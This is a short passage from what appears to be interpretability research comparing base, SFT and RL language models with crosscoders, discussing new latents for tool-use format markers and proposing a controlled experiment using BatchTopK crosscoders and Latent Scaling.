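Tool use looks like an exception, since RL seems to have produced new features for it. It depends on an exact format that the base model never produced in the tests, so new latents for the format's markers would be unsurprising. But a shared concept can also end up among the latents that a partitioned crosscoder reserves for one model, so the base model may also represent the markers when it reads them.

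The SFT and RL models could help settle the question, because both start from the same base model and train on the same problems. Researchers could choose learning rates so that SFT and RL change the activations by similar amounts, train a BatchTopK crosscoder on the base, SFT and RL models, and apply Latent Scaling to its exclusive latents. If SFT still produced many more model-specific latents than RL, the sparsity rule and the size of the activation change would no longer explain the difference. The swap readout could then show which shared latents each kind of training had made the model use on different tokens.
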